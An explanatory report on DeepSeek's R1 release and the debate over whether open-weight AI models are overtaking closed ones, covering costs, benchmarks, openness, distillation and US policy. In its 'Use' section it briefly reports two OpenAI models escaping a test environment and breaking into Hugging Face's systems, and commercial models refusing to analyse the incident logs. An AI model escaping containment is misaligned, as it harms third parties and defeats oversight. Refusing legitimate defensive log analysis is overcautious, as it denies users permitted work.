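# Did DeepSeek show open AI models beating closed ones? The open-source reading and the dumping interpretation

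## What DeepSeek released in January 2025, and what an open model is

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an AI model called R1. Anyone could download it for free, and it scored close to the best model OpenAI then offered the public. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, saw the release as a win for open models over closed ones. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called it AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. Others came to see free Chinese models as dumping, an economic attack meant to take the profit out of American AI. All of them were arguing over the same facts about how good R1 was, what it cost and how open it was.

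### The company and the release

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades with the help of AI. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, had earlier co-founded the fund. According to Ma (2025), in *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek, the Chinese AI startup*, Liang began buying thousands of Nvidia processors in 2021. By 2022 the fund had 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), and Liang started DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023. Pajot (2025), in *A “DeepSeek Moment”?*, a memo for the French institute IFRI, put the staff at 143 when R1 came out and wrote that generous initial funding let the company do research without having to make a profit.

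The main part of the release was R1's weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. DeepSeek (2025) published them under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to use, alter and sell the work. The company also released six smaller models, a paper on how it had trained R1, and an API, a paid connection through which other companies' software can send requests to the model. People could also chat with R1 by switching on a "Deep Thinking" mode on DeepSeek's website or in its free phone app, according to the press release in Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*.

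R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers and can catch errors or switch approaches along the way. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning. They have the model attempt many problems and adjust its weights to make successful attempts more likely. OpenAI had released its own reasoning model, o1, only months earlier, without publishing the details of its training.

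DeepSeek did not. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from V3-Base, the raw version of a general language model that the company had released in December 2024. They gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program could check. For every problem the model produced 16 attempts. Each attempt $i$ earned a reward $r_i$ for a correct result in the required format, and the training procedure then compared it with the rest of its group:

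$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

A positive $A_i$ means that the attempt beat its group's average, and training then made similar text more likely; a negative one had the opposite effect. Nobody had to write out worked solutions for the model to imitate. This first version, R1-Zero, improved during training from 15.6% to 77.9% accuracy on a hard mathematics competition for high-school students. But its reasoning was difficult to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, Guo and colleagues therefore started with thousands of examples of readable reasoning, and added further reinforcement learning and ordinary training on about 800,000 selected examples.

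### How R1 compared with o1

DeepSeek announced R1 as "on par with OpenAI-o1". The scores that Guo and colleagues published support that claim on some tests but not others.

| Test | What it measures | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 71.5 | 75.7 |
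| SimpleQA | Recall of obscure facts | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1's two leads are too small to mean much. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so R1's 0.6-point lead there is about a fifth of one problem. OpenAI's o1 was far ahead on SimpleQA and also led on Aider, a code-editing test, by 61.7 to 53.3. DeepSeek could not easily use o1 from mainland China, so Guo and colleagues copied its scores from OpenAI's reports instead of running both models under the same conditions, which weakens the comparison.

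Some evidence from outside the company came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers. On 24 January, R1 shared first place with o1 and an experimental Google model in the site's ranking that corrects for length and formatting. Overall, R1 matched o1 in mathematics and much of programming but still trailed it in factual knowledge. That was remarkable for a free download, but it doesn't put R1 clearly ahead of the closed model.

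### The $5.6 million figure

Much of the excitement was about cost. ITPro's *Chinese AI firm DeepSeek has Silicon Valley flustered* put R1's at around $5.5 million and set it against the $100 million or more that large technology companies were spending on their projects. The number actually belongs to V3, the model underneath R1. It comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), where DeepSeek worked it out by a simple multiplication:

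2.788 million GPU hours × $2 per GPU hour = $5.576 million

A GPU hour is one processor running for one hour. DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which are weaker than the H100 chips that US export rules kept out of China, and the main phase of training took a little under two months. The $2 per GPU hour is an assumed rental price. DeepSeek owned its data centres, so the total is roughly what someone else would have paid to rent the machines for the final training run.

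DeepSeek said in the same report that the $5.6 million excludes earlier research and "ablation" experiments, in which researchers change one part of a design to see what difference it makes. Pajot pointed out that it also leaves out infrastructure and salaries. He cited an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had 10,000 H100s and that its hardware would have required $1.6 billion of investment, which he found more plausible. If the estimate is right, it weakens the claim that DeepSeek operated on a very small budget. The $5.6 million could still be accurate, because it covers a single training run, while the $1.6 billion covers equipment that can be used for many.

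The figure also excluded the work that turned V3 into R1. In a later revision of their paper, Guo and colleagues put that work, including the R1-Zero experiment, at 147,000 GPU hours, or $294,000 at the same rental price. The two costs total about $5.9 million.

DeepSeek has not published V3's training data or full training code, so nobody can repeat the run exactly, but it is easy to check whether the reported 2.8 million GPU hours are plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general formulas for the computation that training requires to V3's published size and amount of training text, and estimates about 2.5 million GPU hours, close to the reported figure. The total is low partly because V3 is a "mixture of experts" model. It has 671 billion parameters (another word for its weights) but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or a piece of one),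 so it needs far less computation than its size suggests.

Specialists were less surprised than the public. "The models they built are fantastic, but they aren't miracles either," the Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon said in an article in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The journalist Lovely reported that Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, also thought the efficiency gain was roughly in line with the long-run trend in algorithms. The narrow claim that DeepSeek's final training run was cheap therefore holds up fairly well, but the popular version does not hold up, because it says a small company matched OpenAI for under six million dollars in total.

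### Prices, the app and the fall in Nvidia's shares

DeepSeek charged users $0.55 per million tokens of input to R1 and $2.19 per million tokens of output. OpenAI's *o1* page lists $15 and $60, about 27 times as much for each. Some reports gave a wider gap. ITPro, for example, compared $0.14 with $7.50, but those are the companies' discounted rates for input that their systems have recently processed and stored.

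Prices alone don't show how much of the 27-fold difference came from OpenAI's margin, how much came from DeepSeek's lower costs, or whether DeepSeek was selling at a loss, so the ratio can't be read as a measure of R1's efficiency. Lovely inferred from Amodei's remarks that American companies had probably been earning healthy margins until DeepSeek undercut them. The dumping interpretation depends heavily on DeepSeek having sold at a loss.

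On Monday 27 January, a week after R1's release, DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the top free app in Apple's US App Store. Reuters' *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025) says the app had been out since 10 January, before R1 was released, and describes it as running on V3. The ranking is therefore good evidence of sudden public interest in DeepSeek, but weaker evidence about R1 itself.

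Nvidia's shares closed down 16.86% the same day. The company lost $589 billion in market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day, according to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). Investors feared that if good models needed so few chips, the huge spending on AI data centres would prove to be a mistake. Lovely put the losses at nearly $1 trillion, counting other American AI infrastructure stocks.

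The timing of the fall is a little odd, since the $5.6 million figure had been public since December. The fall also didn't last. When Lovely wrote in February, Nvidia's shares were down only one percent for the month, and the rental price of its H100 chips had gone up, which suggested that cheaper AI was increasing demand for computing power. The fall shows how seriously investors took DeepSeek for a few days, but it is weak evidence of whether open models were beating closed ones, because Nvidia sells chips to the makers of both.

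### Open-weight, open-source and closed models

DeepSeek called R1 "fully open-source", and most of the press followed. Whether that is right depends on which of two meanings the term has.

The developer of a closed (or proprietary) model, such as OpenAI's o1, keeps the weights and offers the model only through an app or a paid interface. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model under a licence. Strictly, a model is open-source only if the developer also releases the code and enough about the training data for others to study the model and rebuild it, but people commonly call any open-weight model open-source. Goldman (2025), in *DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open-source*, used the word in this looser way and also mentioned that DeepSeek had not released R1's training data.

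R1 is open-weight. A company can run it on its own machines without sending any data to China, retrain it for a special purpose and sell the result, and DeepSeek has no practical way to take back the downloaded copies. DeepSeek also described its method in some detail in its papers, but it held back the training data and most of the training code. For V3-Base, Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025) found little beyond code to load and compress the model, and they judged that DeepSeek had not published enough to replicate any of its models.

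That puts R1 outside the strict definition. The best-known version is from the Open Source Initiative, which has long set the standard for open-source software. To meet it, developers must disclose information about their training data and release code complete enough for others to understand how the training was done, according to ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is “flawed”, experts say*. An analyst for the Initiative confirmed that DeepSeek's model did not qualify, according to the Open Data Institute (ODI), a London research organisation. The Initiative published the ODI's criticism on its website as *If DeepSeek wants to be a real disruptor* (2025).

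Two ODI researchers also scored R1 on seven aspects of data transparency, such as whether the developer lists its data sources and whether it has checked them for copyrighted or personal material. R1 got the lowest grade on six and scored slightly worse overall than GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model. Open weights therefore don't guarantee that a developer is open about anything else.

Peter Zaitsev, founder of the software company Percona, criticized the strict definition, telling ITPro that it was a "one size fits all" approach to something that is really a spectrum. The index that Blankvoort and Dingemanse wrote for does grade models on a scale. They placed DeepSeek's in the middle, a little more open than Meta's Llama and well short of OLMo, a model from the American research institute Ai2 that they treated as the standard for openness. They suspected that DeepSeek was deliberately keeping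 its data secret. If its real advantage was a carefully filtered dataset, it could publish its techniques without much fear that a competitor would soon overtake it. That is a guess, but it would explain why a company would release a finished model without the data used to train it.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer asks the stronger model many questions, collects its answers, often with the reasoning written out, and trains the other model to produce similar text. This is much cheaper than developing the same abilities through reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues used distillation to make the six small models in the release. They took existing open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, and trained them on the same 800,000 examples they had used for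 R1. DeepSeek reported that the two largest matched o1-mini, OpenAI's smaller reasoning model. The company also allowed customers to train other models on the outputs they got from R1 through the API.

A developer can distil a closed model too, since it needs only the model's answers. Within days of the release, OpenAI was looking into whether DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. The ODI pointed out that without DeepSeek's training data, outsiders could not establish whether it had used data from its competitors.

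## January 2025: LeCun and Hugging Face say open models are overtaking closed ones

On 24 January 2025, four days after R1 came out, LeCun wrote on Threads that people were wrong to conclude from DeepSeek's performance that China was surpassing the United States in AI. "The correct reading is: 'Open source models are surpassing proprietary ones,'" he wrote. He repeated the message on LinkedIn that weekend.

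### LeCun's argument

Kellogg's *what’s this?* reproduces LeCun's whole post. LeCun wrote that DeepSeek had benefited from open research and open software, such as PyTorch, a free library for building neural networks, and Meta's Llama models. He said DeepSeek had then added its own ideas and published the result, so everyone else could benefit from it too. LeCun had a stake in this account, since both of his examples came from Meta, where he worked.

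The history is mostly right, although R1 relied less on Llama than the post implies. DeepSeek built R1 on its own V3-Base and used Llama's weights only for some of the small distilled models.

It doesn't follow from this that open models are "surpassing" closed ones, though. Closed developers also use PyTorch and read published papers, and after January 2025 they could read DeepSeek's without publishing their own. Open publication helps every lab, including those that publish nothing, so LeCun's conclusion holds only if labs that share their work improve faster than labs that only use the work of others. Komninos Chatzipapas, the founder of HeraHaven.AI, made a version of this argument to ITPro, saying that open models have a "compounding effect" because organisations that build on each other's work get further than they would alone. Camden Woollven of GRC International Group replied, in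 effect, that closed companies can put far more money into development and safety testing.

Peter van der Putten, an AI researcher at Leiden University, suggested to ITPro that challengers such as DeepSeek give their models away because they have little to lose, and may close them as their markets mature. Meta is the clearest example of this so far.

### Meta's retreat and LeCun's later views

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had defended open models on somewhat different grounds from LeCun. According to The Japan Times (2025), he had argued that building new products on an American model was key to keeping the US ahead of China. A strong free model from China weakened that argument but supported LeCun's.

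Meta stopped releasing its best models. After critics called Llama 4 a poor return on a huge investment, Zuckerberg set up a new "superintelligence" lab. LeCun called the change of strategy a mistake, according to Ynetnews' *AI pioneer warns China could outpace the West*. He told Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving, and he now runs AMI, a company working on AI systems that model the physical world.

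In October 2026 Meta partly reversed course. Its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced an 816-billion-parameter model under a licence with "limited commercial terms" that lets many developers use it for free. R1's MIT licence has no such limits. Meta, which LeCun had held up as a source of open AI, also kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, to itself, as Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) reported.

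LeCun's claims have since become more cautious. At Davos he said that the best open models came from China, not the West, according to AI-RADAR's *LeCun and the Rise of Chinese Open Source Models*. In a 2026 speech at the United Nations, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he said that a worldwide open effort "could actually surpass" proprietary systems. This was a hope for the future, whereas his January 2025 post described something already happening. He had in mind Project Tapestry, in which countries, universities and companies would each train a shared model on their own data and exchange only the parameters. He said he had tried to interest Meta's leadership in the idea, but it "didn't quite fly".

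In July 2026 he went further and said there was no longer any credible Western provider of open AI platforms. "They're all Chinese," he said, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. He worried that a political decision could cut off access to Chinese models overnight, as The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reported. A government could stop the next release, though it couldn't recall weights that people had already downloaded. LeCun had told people in 2025 not to think about DeepSeek in terms of countries, but eighteen months later the nationality of open models had become one of his main concerns.

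### Hugging Face's version

Hugging Face runs a website where developers publish and download open models, so it benefits when they spread. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said in The New York Times (2025) that in a technology race "the best way to compete is to share code". Open Source Ecology's *Open AI* quotes the remark.

Delangue thought China's role mattered, whereas LeCun considered it beside the point. On 2 December 2024, seven weeks before R1, Delangue posted his forecasts for 2025 under the name clem (2024), including that China would move to the front in AI "as a consequence of leading the open-source AI race". If he is right, LeCun's two readings can both be true, because China gets ahead through openness. In the same post, Delangue marked as fulfilled his earlier prediction that open models would match the best closed ones in 2024, citing Alibaba's QwQ, so he evidently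 thought they had reached parity before R1.

By his own account, his forecast about China did not come true on time. In August 2026 he told CNBC that Chinese developers dominated open models and might dominate at the frontier "by the end of this year or next year", according to Quartz (2026). He blamed American labs for "building in silos" while Chinese labs shared their work.

Delangue also saw a danger in depending on Chinese models. DeepSeek's model would not discuss the 1989 events in Tiananmen Square, even when it could otherwise write a history of the 1980s. He warned on a French podcast that a China far ahead in AI could spread cultural views that Western countries might not want, according to ITdaily's *Hugging Face concerned about ‘censored’ Chinese open source models*. People who build on a published model also take on its developer's restrictions unless they retrain it, which qualifies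 LeCun's point that everyone benefits from such a model.

### Open-R1

Within days of R1's release, Hugging Face began a public attempt to rebuild it. Hugging Face's *Open R1* describes the aim as supplying "the missing pieces of the R1 pipeline", chiefly the data and training code that DeepSeek had held back. The plan, copied by the software index Ecosyste.ms, had three stages:

- collect R1's written-out reasoning and use it to reproduce the small distilled models
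- repeat the reinforcement learning that had produced R1-Zero, which would probably require large new sets of problems
- take a raw base model through the whole sequence of training steps

*Open-R1* reported that after a week Hugging Face's team could reproduce DeepSeek's scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. On 10 February the team released 220,000 worked solutions generated with R1. Models trained on them matched DeepSeek's own distilled models, according to Ecosyste.ms. Scores in later tests still differed slightly from those DeepSeek had published. Hugging Face's *OpenR1 Distill 7B* attributes the differences to the number of answers sampled per question, which DeepSeek had not fully specified.

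These results confirm that some of DeepSeek's scores were genuine and that outsiders could pass R1's reasoning on to smaller models. They don't confirm how DeepSeek trained R1 or what it cost, because training on R1's outputs requires R1 to exist already. Ecosyste.ms' *Open R1* recorded in spring 2026 that nobody had updated the repository for seven months, and the repository's front page still described the project as a work in progress.

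### The review of January 2026

Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026) argued instead that R1 mattered because its licence let companies freely download and adapt an advanced reasoning model, and because it convinced Chinese companies they could compete. It said that R1's "real significance was not whether it was the strongest model at the time".

The figures are about the spread of open models:

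- R1 became the most liked model in the site's history.
- Baidu, which had released nothing on Hugging Face in 2024, made over 100 releases in 2025, and ByteDance and Tencent increased theirs eight or nine times.
- Among models less than a year old, people downloaded more from China than from any other country.

LeCun's prediction that others would profit from DeepSeek's work also held up. In November 2025 the American company Deep Cogito released Cogito v2.1, which it had made by further training DeepSeek's V3. Hugging Face called it the leading US open-weight model of the time. But none of these figures compares open models with closed ones.

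### Amodei's essay and Wolf's reply

Dario Amodei made that comparison at the end of January 2025 in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that DeepSeek's V3, not R1, performed close to American models seven to ten months older and cost a good deal less, though the difference was nowhere near the ratios people were suggesting. He also argued that the US should keep advanced chips out of China.

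Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, found the essay "quite painful to read". In *Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face on Dario's "On DeepSeek and Export Controls"*, he objected that Amodei relied mostly on internal evaluations that Anthropic had not published, and compared DeepSeek's published training cost with a vague "few" tens of millions of dollars for Anthropic's own model. Wolf also objected to the talk of a race between countries. He argued that such talk might make sense if both sides kept their models closed, but anyone in Africa, Europe or America could now download DeepSeek's model and run it without sending data to China. He added that spreading AI across many independent providers would protect users from one company's outages.

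Wolf was right that readers couldn't check Amodei's numbers, but later outside measurements were close to them. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* compared models by their scores on an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. V3 matched Claude 3 Opus, a closed model released 9.8 months earlier, and that gap is near the top of Amodei's range.

Wolf and Amodei were partly discussing different things when they wrote about the race. Anyone can download and use an open model, but training the next one takes chips, which Amodei wanted to control. Wolf expected teams all over the world to release open reasoning models within months. Many did, but the strongest models have mostly been Chinese.

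### Best scores

Whether open models are "surpassing" closed ones depends on what one measures: the best score, the speed of improvement or the number of users.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the most recent comparison of scores. For each open-weight model, Raschka measured the time from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index to the day the open model's weights became public.

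| Open-weight model | Country | Year | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | US | 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | US | 2026 | 175 |

R1's 130-day lag is the time between the release of o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model, and the release of R1. On this measure, open models had not overtaken closed ones when LeCun wrote his post. R1 was over four months behind, further than Meta's Llama had been the previous summer.

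Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has probably come closest of any open model. When Moonshot first offered it in October 2026, it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's separate Intelligence Index, above three leading closed models at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). By 4 December it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Raschka's figure for it had meanwhile grown from 64 days to 93, only because a month had passed without a better open model.

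The gap also depends on the kind of test. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) analyzed 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions are not publicly available. This is probably because developers of open models train on the public questions or very similar ones. The private figure may be somewhat too high, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which can degrade their performance, and because OpenAI has access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private tests. In cybersecurity, the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

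### Speed of improvement

If open models stayed four months behind closed ones, they would be improving at the same pace. They have to narrow that gap to overtake closed models, and the evidence conflicts on whether they are narrowing it.

According to yaroslavvb, the gap fell from almost ten months at V3 to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. In the 17-benchmark analysis, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since. The two disagree partly because yaroslavvb starts from V3, which came out less than a month before R1 and was not a reasoning model, so the jump to R1 counts as part of the trend. Epoch AI had earlier found an average gap of three months on its own index of general capability, and it gives four months for the period since January 2026. These results don't look like open models steadily overtaking closed ones. Nathan Lambert, who writes the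 newsletter Interconnects, says open models are in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

### Use

Chinese models accounted for 41% of Hugging Face downloads in the year to August 2026, more than any other country's, according to The Next Web's *American models broke into Hugging Face*. This is strong evidence that Chinese open models have overtaken American ones, but it doesn't compare them with closed models, which nobody can download. In January 2025, one of Goldman's interviewees called OpenAI the most used platform "by orders of magnitude", and download counts can't show how far that has changed.

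An open model can still be the better choice for a particular job even if it doesn't score higher. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When the company tried to analyse the attack, commercial American models refused to process the logs because the logs contained working attack code. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines, which kept the stolen passwords and other sensitive data in-house.

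### Open, or Chinese?

R1 was both open and Chinese, so its success alone can't show which of the two mattered. If openness were the main cause of fast progress, American open models should have kept pace with Chinese ones.

Open models have not overtaken closed ones. On 3 December 2026, by Raschka's count, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models, and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. In the 17-benchmark analysis, the gap since July 2024 is almost the same whether the analysis includes all open models or only Chinese ones, so Chinese developers have led among open models for most of that time. Before July 2024, the gap was notably larger for Chinese models alone.

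This counts against LeCun's advice to ignore China, but it doesn't show that being Chinese helps. The strongest American labs keep their best models closed, so Ergo and Muse Spark Open don't represent the best that American researchers can do. Some evidence also supports LeCun. Hugging Face's review describes Chinese AI before R1 as largely closed, and Moonshot as one of the companies that switched to open releases in 2025. Moonshot now makes the best open-weight model in the world. It reached that position after the switch, though much else changed in those two years.

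### The distillation objection

If Chinese developers train their models on the answers of closed American ones, some of the apparent strength of open research comes from closed research. A lab that relies on this method also has to wait for the stronger model to come out, which would help explain why open models stay close behind closed ones without overtaking them.

Within days of LeCun's post in January 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation, which it suspected was by DeepSeek, but it did not publish the evidence. In the revised version of their paper, Guo and colleagues said they had not deliberately included text generated by OpenAI's models in V3-Base's training data. They acknowledged that the web pages they had collected contained many answers generated by those models, so V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly.

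In September 2026 three US security agencies took up the charge, accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended the practice as a standard technique, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

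The importance of distillation is still disputed. One US official told Reuters that Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view fits R1 better, because R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used no worked solutions, although its base model's training data may have included some. There is less evidence about the newer models. If American companies are more wary of breaking a competitor's terms, distillation could account for part of the difference between Kimi and Ergo, and neither openness nor better Chinese research would explain that part.

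## Andreessen's Sputnik post and the campaign for American open models, 2025 to early 2026

On 24 January 2025, the same day as LeCun's post, Marc Andreessen wrote on X that R1 was one of the most impressive breakthroughs he had ever seen "and as open source, a profound gift to the world". Two days later he called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", as Hetzner reported in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’* (2025).

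Andreessen's "gift" post is consistent with LeCun's view, since a gift to the world benefits anyone who downloads it. His Sputnik post returns to the idea of a contest between nations, which LeCun had just called a misreading. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, the US government responded with an expensive crash programme in science and engineering, and American astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969.

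Andreessen didn't explain how R1 could be both. Over the next year his venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), developed a position that allowed for both: American companies could profit from what DeepSeek had given away, but the US needed strong open models of its own.

### Whether the comparison fits

Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank for innovation policy, told a House subcommittee in April 2025 that the comparison was misleading. In *Written Testimony of Tim Fist* (2025), he gave three reasons:

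- Sputnik was a leap in capability, whereas DeepSeek's best work was about eight months behind the leading American models.
- The Soviet Union kept its technology secret, whereas DeepSeek gave its models away.
- Soviet engineers used Soviet technology, whereas DeepSeek used Nvidia's chips and the Transformer, a design for language models that came from Google.

Fist's eight-month figure applies to V3, not R1. It comes from comparing V3 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had reportedly finished training about eight months earlier. By Raschka's count, R1 was only a little over four months behind. DeepSeek was behind on both measures, so Fist's point still holds.

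DeepSeek came closer to a leap in lowering costs. Fist estimated that V3 cost about a tenth as much to train as equivalent American models from eight months before. He thought this was close to the industry's trend, in which the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about fourfold a year. But over eight months that trend gives a reduction of only $4^{8/12} \approx 2.5$ times, so by his own figures DeepSeek beat it by a factor of about four. That factor is rough because the figure for Sonnet's training cost is an outside estimate, but Fist was probably too dismissive of DeepSeek's savings.

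Malik (2025), in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, also thought R1 mattered for the economics of AI rather than for the technology. He thought that if an American university had made R1, people would have celebrated it without the global uproar, and that the Sputnik comparison revealed more about "American neuroses" than about DeepSeek. Yasir Atalan, in CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, objected that a satellite launch is a single event, while American and Chinese AI developers continually build on each other's published work.

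Atalan and Fist rejected the comparison but supported the policy. Atalan wanted tax credits for investment in open-source AI, and Fist wanted government prizes for American developers who released open models.

### Rampell's essay

On 31 January, a16z partner Rampell published the firm's first long argument about DeepSeek, *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People* (2025). Rampell thought the Sputnik comparison probably understated the event, because a rocket takes a long time to build but anyone can copy software instantly. AI might also become the source of almost all the information people consume, and whoever controls it could then influence what people believe about, for example, the events in Tiananmen Square.

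He mainly criticized President Biden's policy on open models. Rampell said officials had feared that China would copy any model American companies published, but American companies ended up wanting to copy one published by a Chinese company. He thought the restrictions meant to protect America's lead had only limited it.

This argument overstates the restrictions. Rampell wrote that Biden's executive order had sought to "bar open source" as a threat to national security. But Nathan Lambert recalled in Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research* that the order contained little about open models. It treated them like other models, which needed testing before release if their training took more than $10^{26}$ calculations. Fist's figures imply that V3 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$, so an American lab could have trained and released a similar model without coming near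 the threshold.

Martin Casado, another a16z partner, told TechCrunch in *How DeepSeek changed Silicon Valley's AI landscape* (2025) that open source "does not in some way enable China". His claim is hard to reconcile with LeCun's point that DeepSeek had benefited from open American work, though published research helped it much more than Llama's weights did.

Rampell also rejected Neal Khosla's claim on X that DeepSeek was a "psyop" of the Chinese state. He pointed out that China had finished first in the International Mathematical Olympiad from 2019 to 2023, so a major advance from Chinese researchers was no surprise. That record makes it plausible that DeepSeek's work was genuine, but it has no bearing on whether the company was selling below cost. Rampell admitted it was hard to confirm how much money or how many chips DeepSeek had used.

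Rampell expected cheaper AI to increase demand, an outcome known as the Jevons effect. James Watt's improved steam engine got more work out of each ton of coal, but people found so many new uses for steam engines that they burned more coal than before. Rampell thought companies would likewise put cheap AI into almost all software.

The rise in the rental price of Nvidia's H100 chips in February 2025 fits this prediction. But higher demand doesn't guarantee higher profits for the companies that sell models. If the price of an answer falls by 90%, a developer has to sell ten times as many answers to keep its revenue the same. The Jevons effect is therefore a good reply to the investors who sold Nvidia's shares, but it is less reassuring for OpenAI's shareholders.

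Rampell asked in broad terms for the US to embrace open innovation and regulate start-ups lightly. He did not ask for public money to build open models.

On 6 February a16z released *DeepSeek*, a podcast episode on whether DeepSeek was America's Sputnik moment. Sinofsky and Casado (2025) compared it with the history of the internet, drawing on their experience of the fibre-optic boom and of companies such as Cisco and AOL. The show notes link to an article in which Sinofsky called DeepSeek "inevitable". That word fits a normal stage in the history of computing better than a national shock, so people at a16z did not all describe the event the same way.

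### The AI Action Plan

In March 2025 a16z sent the White House *a16z’s Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025), which asked for federal leadership in place of separate state rules, laws against harmful uses of AI instead of rules on developing it, and investment in computing and training. It cited R1 as a warning that other countries could catch up if the US did not put competitiveness first. It gave open models only one sentence, describing continued support for them as "vital". At this stage a16z was campaigning mainly against regulation.

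The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025 (reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). Its section on open models gives practical reasons for supporting them: start-ups can avoid depending on a closed supplier, organisations can keep sensitive data in-house, and academics can run experiments that need access to the weights. It also gives a strategic reason, that open models could become global standards, so America needs "leading open models founded on American values".

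The White House recommended five actions:

- develop a financial market for computing power, so that start-ups and academics don't have to sign long contracts
- work with technology companies to give researchers more computing, models and data through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), then a pilot programme
- build the capacity to run NAIRR over the longer term
- publish a new national strategy for AI research
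- encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models

Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025), in *The State of American AI Policy*, welcomed the plan as part of a shift from "pause AI" to "win the AI race". But some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge the US shared, according to Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025).

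Lambert thought the plan supported open models "for the right reasons", but he saw a gap in its measures. NAIRR divides computing power among many researchers, in portions too small to train a leading model. None of the five actions would pay a lab to build one, whereas the government funded the space programme after Sputnik.

OpenAI responded more directly. After R1, its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness. Nolan (2025) reported in *Open-source AI is ‘China’s game right now’* that OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, as cheaper alternatives to its best closed ones.

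### "China's game right now"

That title comes from Anjney Midha, then a general partner at a16z, speaking at a conference in Riyadh in October 2025. The only exceptions he saw were Mistral in France and a few small, specialised American models. He credited the Action Plan with clearing the way for American developers and predicted that American labs would release a wave of open-weight models within three to five months.

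Six months later, in April 2026, his colleagues Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) were still worried. They wrote in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* that China was leading in open-source development, even if American closed models led the world. Meta's Muse Spark Open and Amazon's Ergo came out only in the last three months of 2026.

The campaign's best-known number is Casado's 80%, which is the share of start-ups using Chinese models among those that use open models, not among all start-ups. If a quarter of start-ups used open models, for example, only a fifth of all start-ups would be using Chinese ones. Ramaswamy and Perault kept the qualification, giving 80% as a share of "developers building with open source tools".

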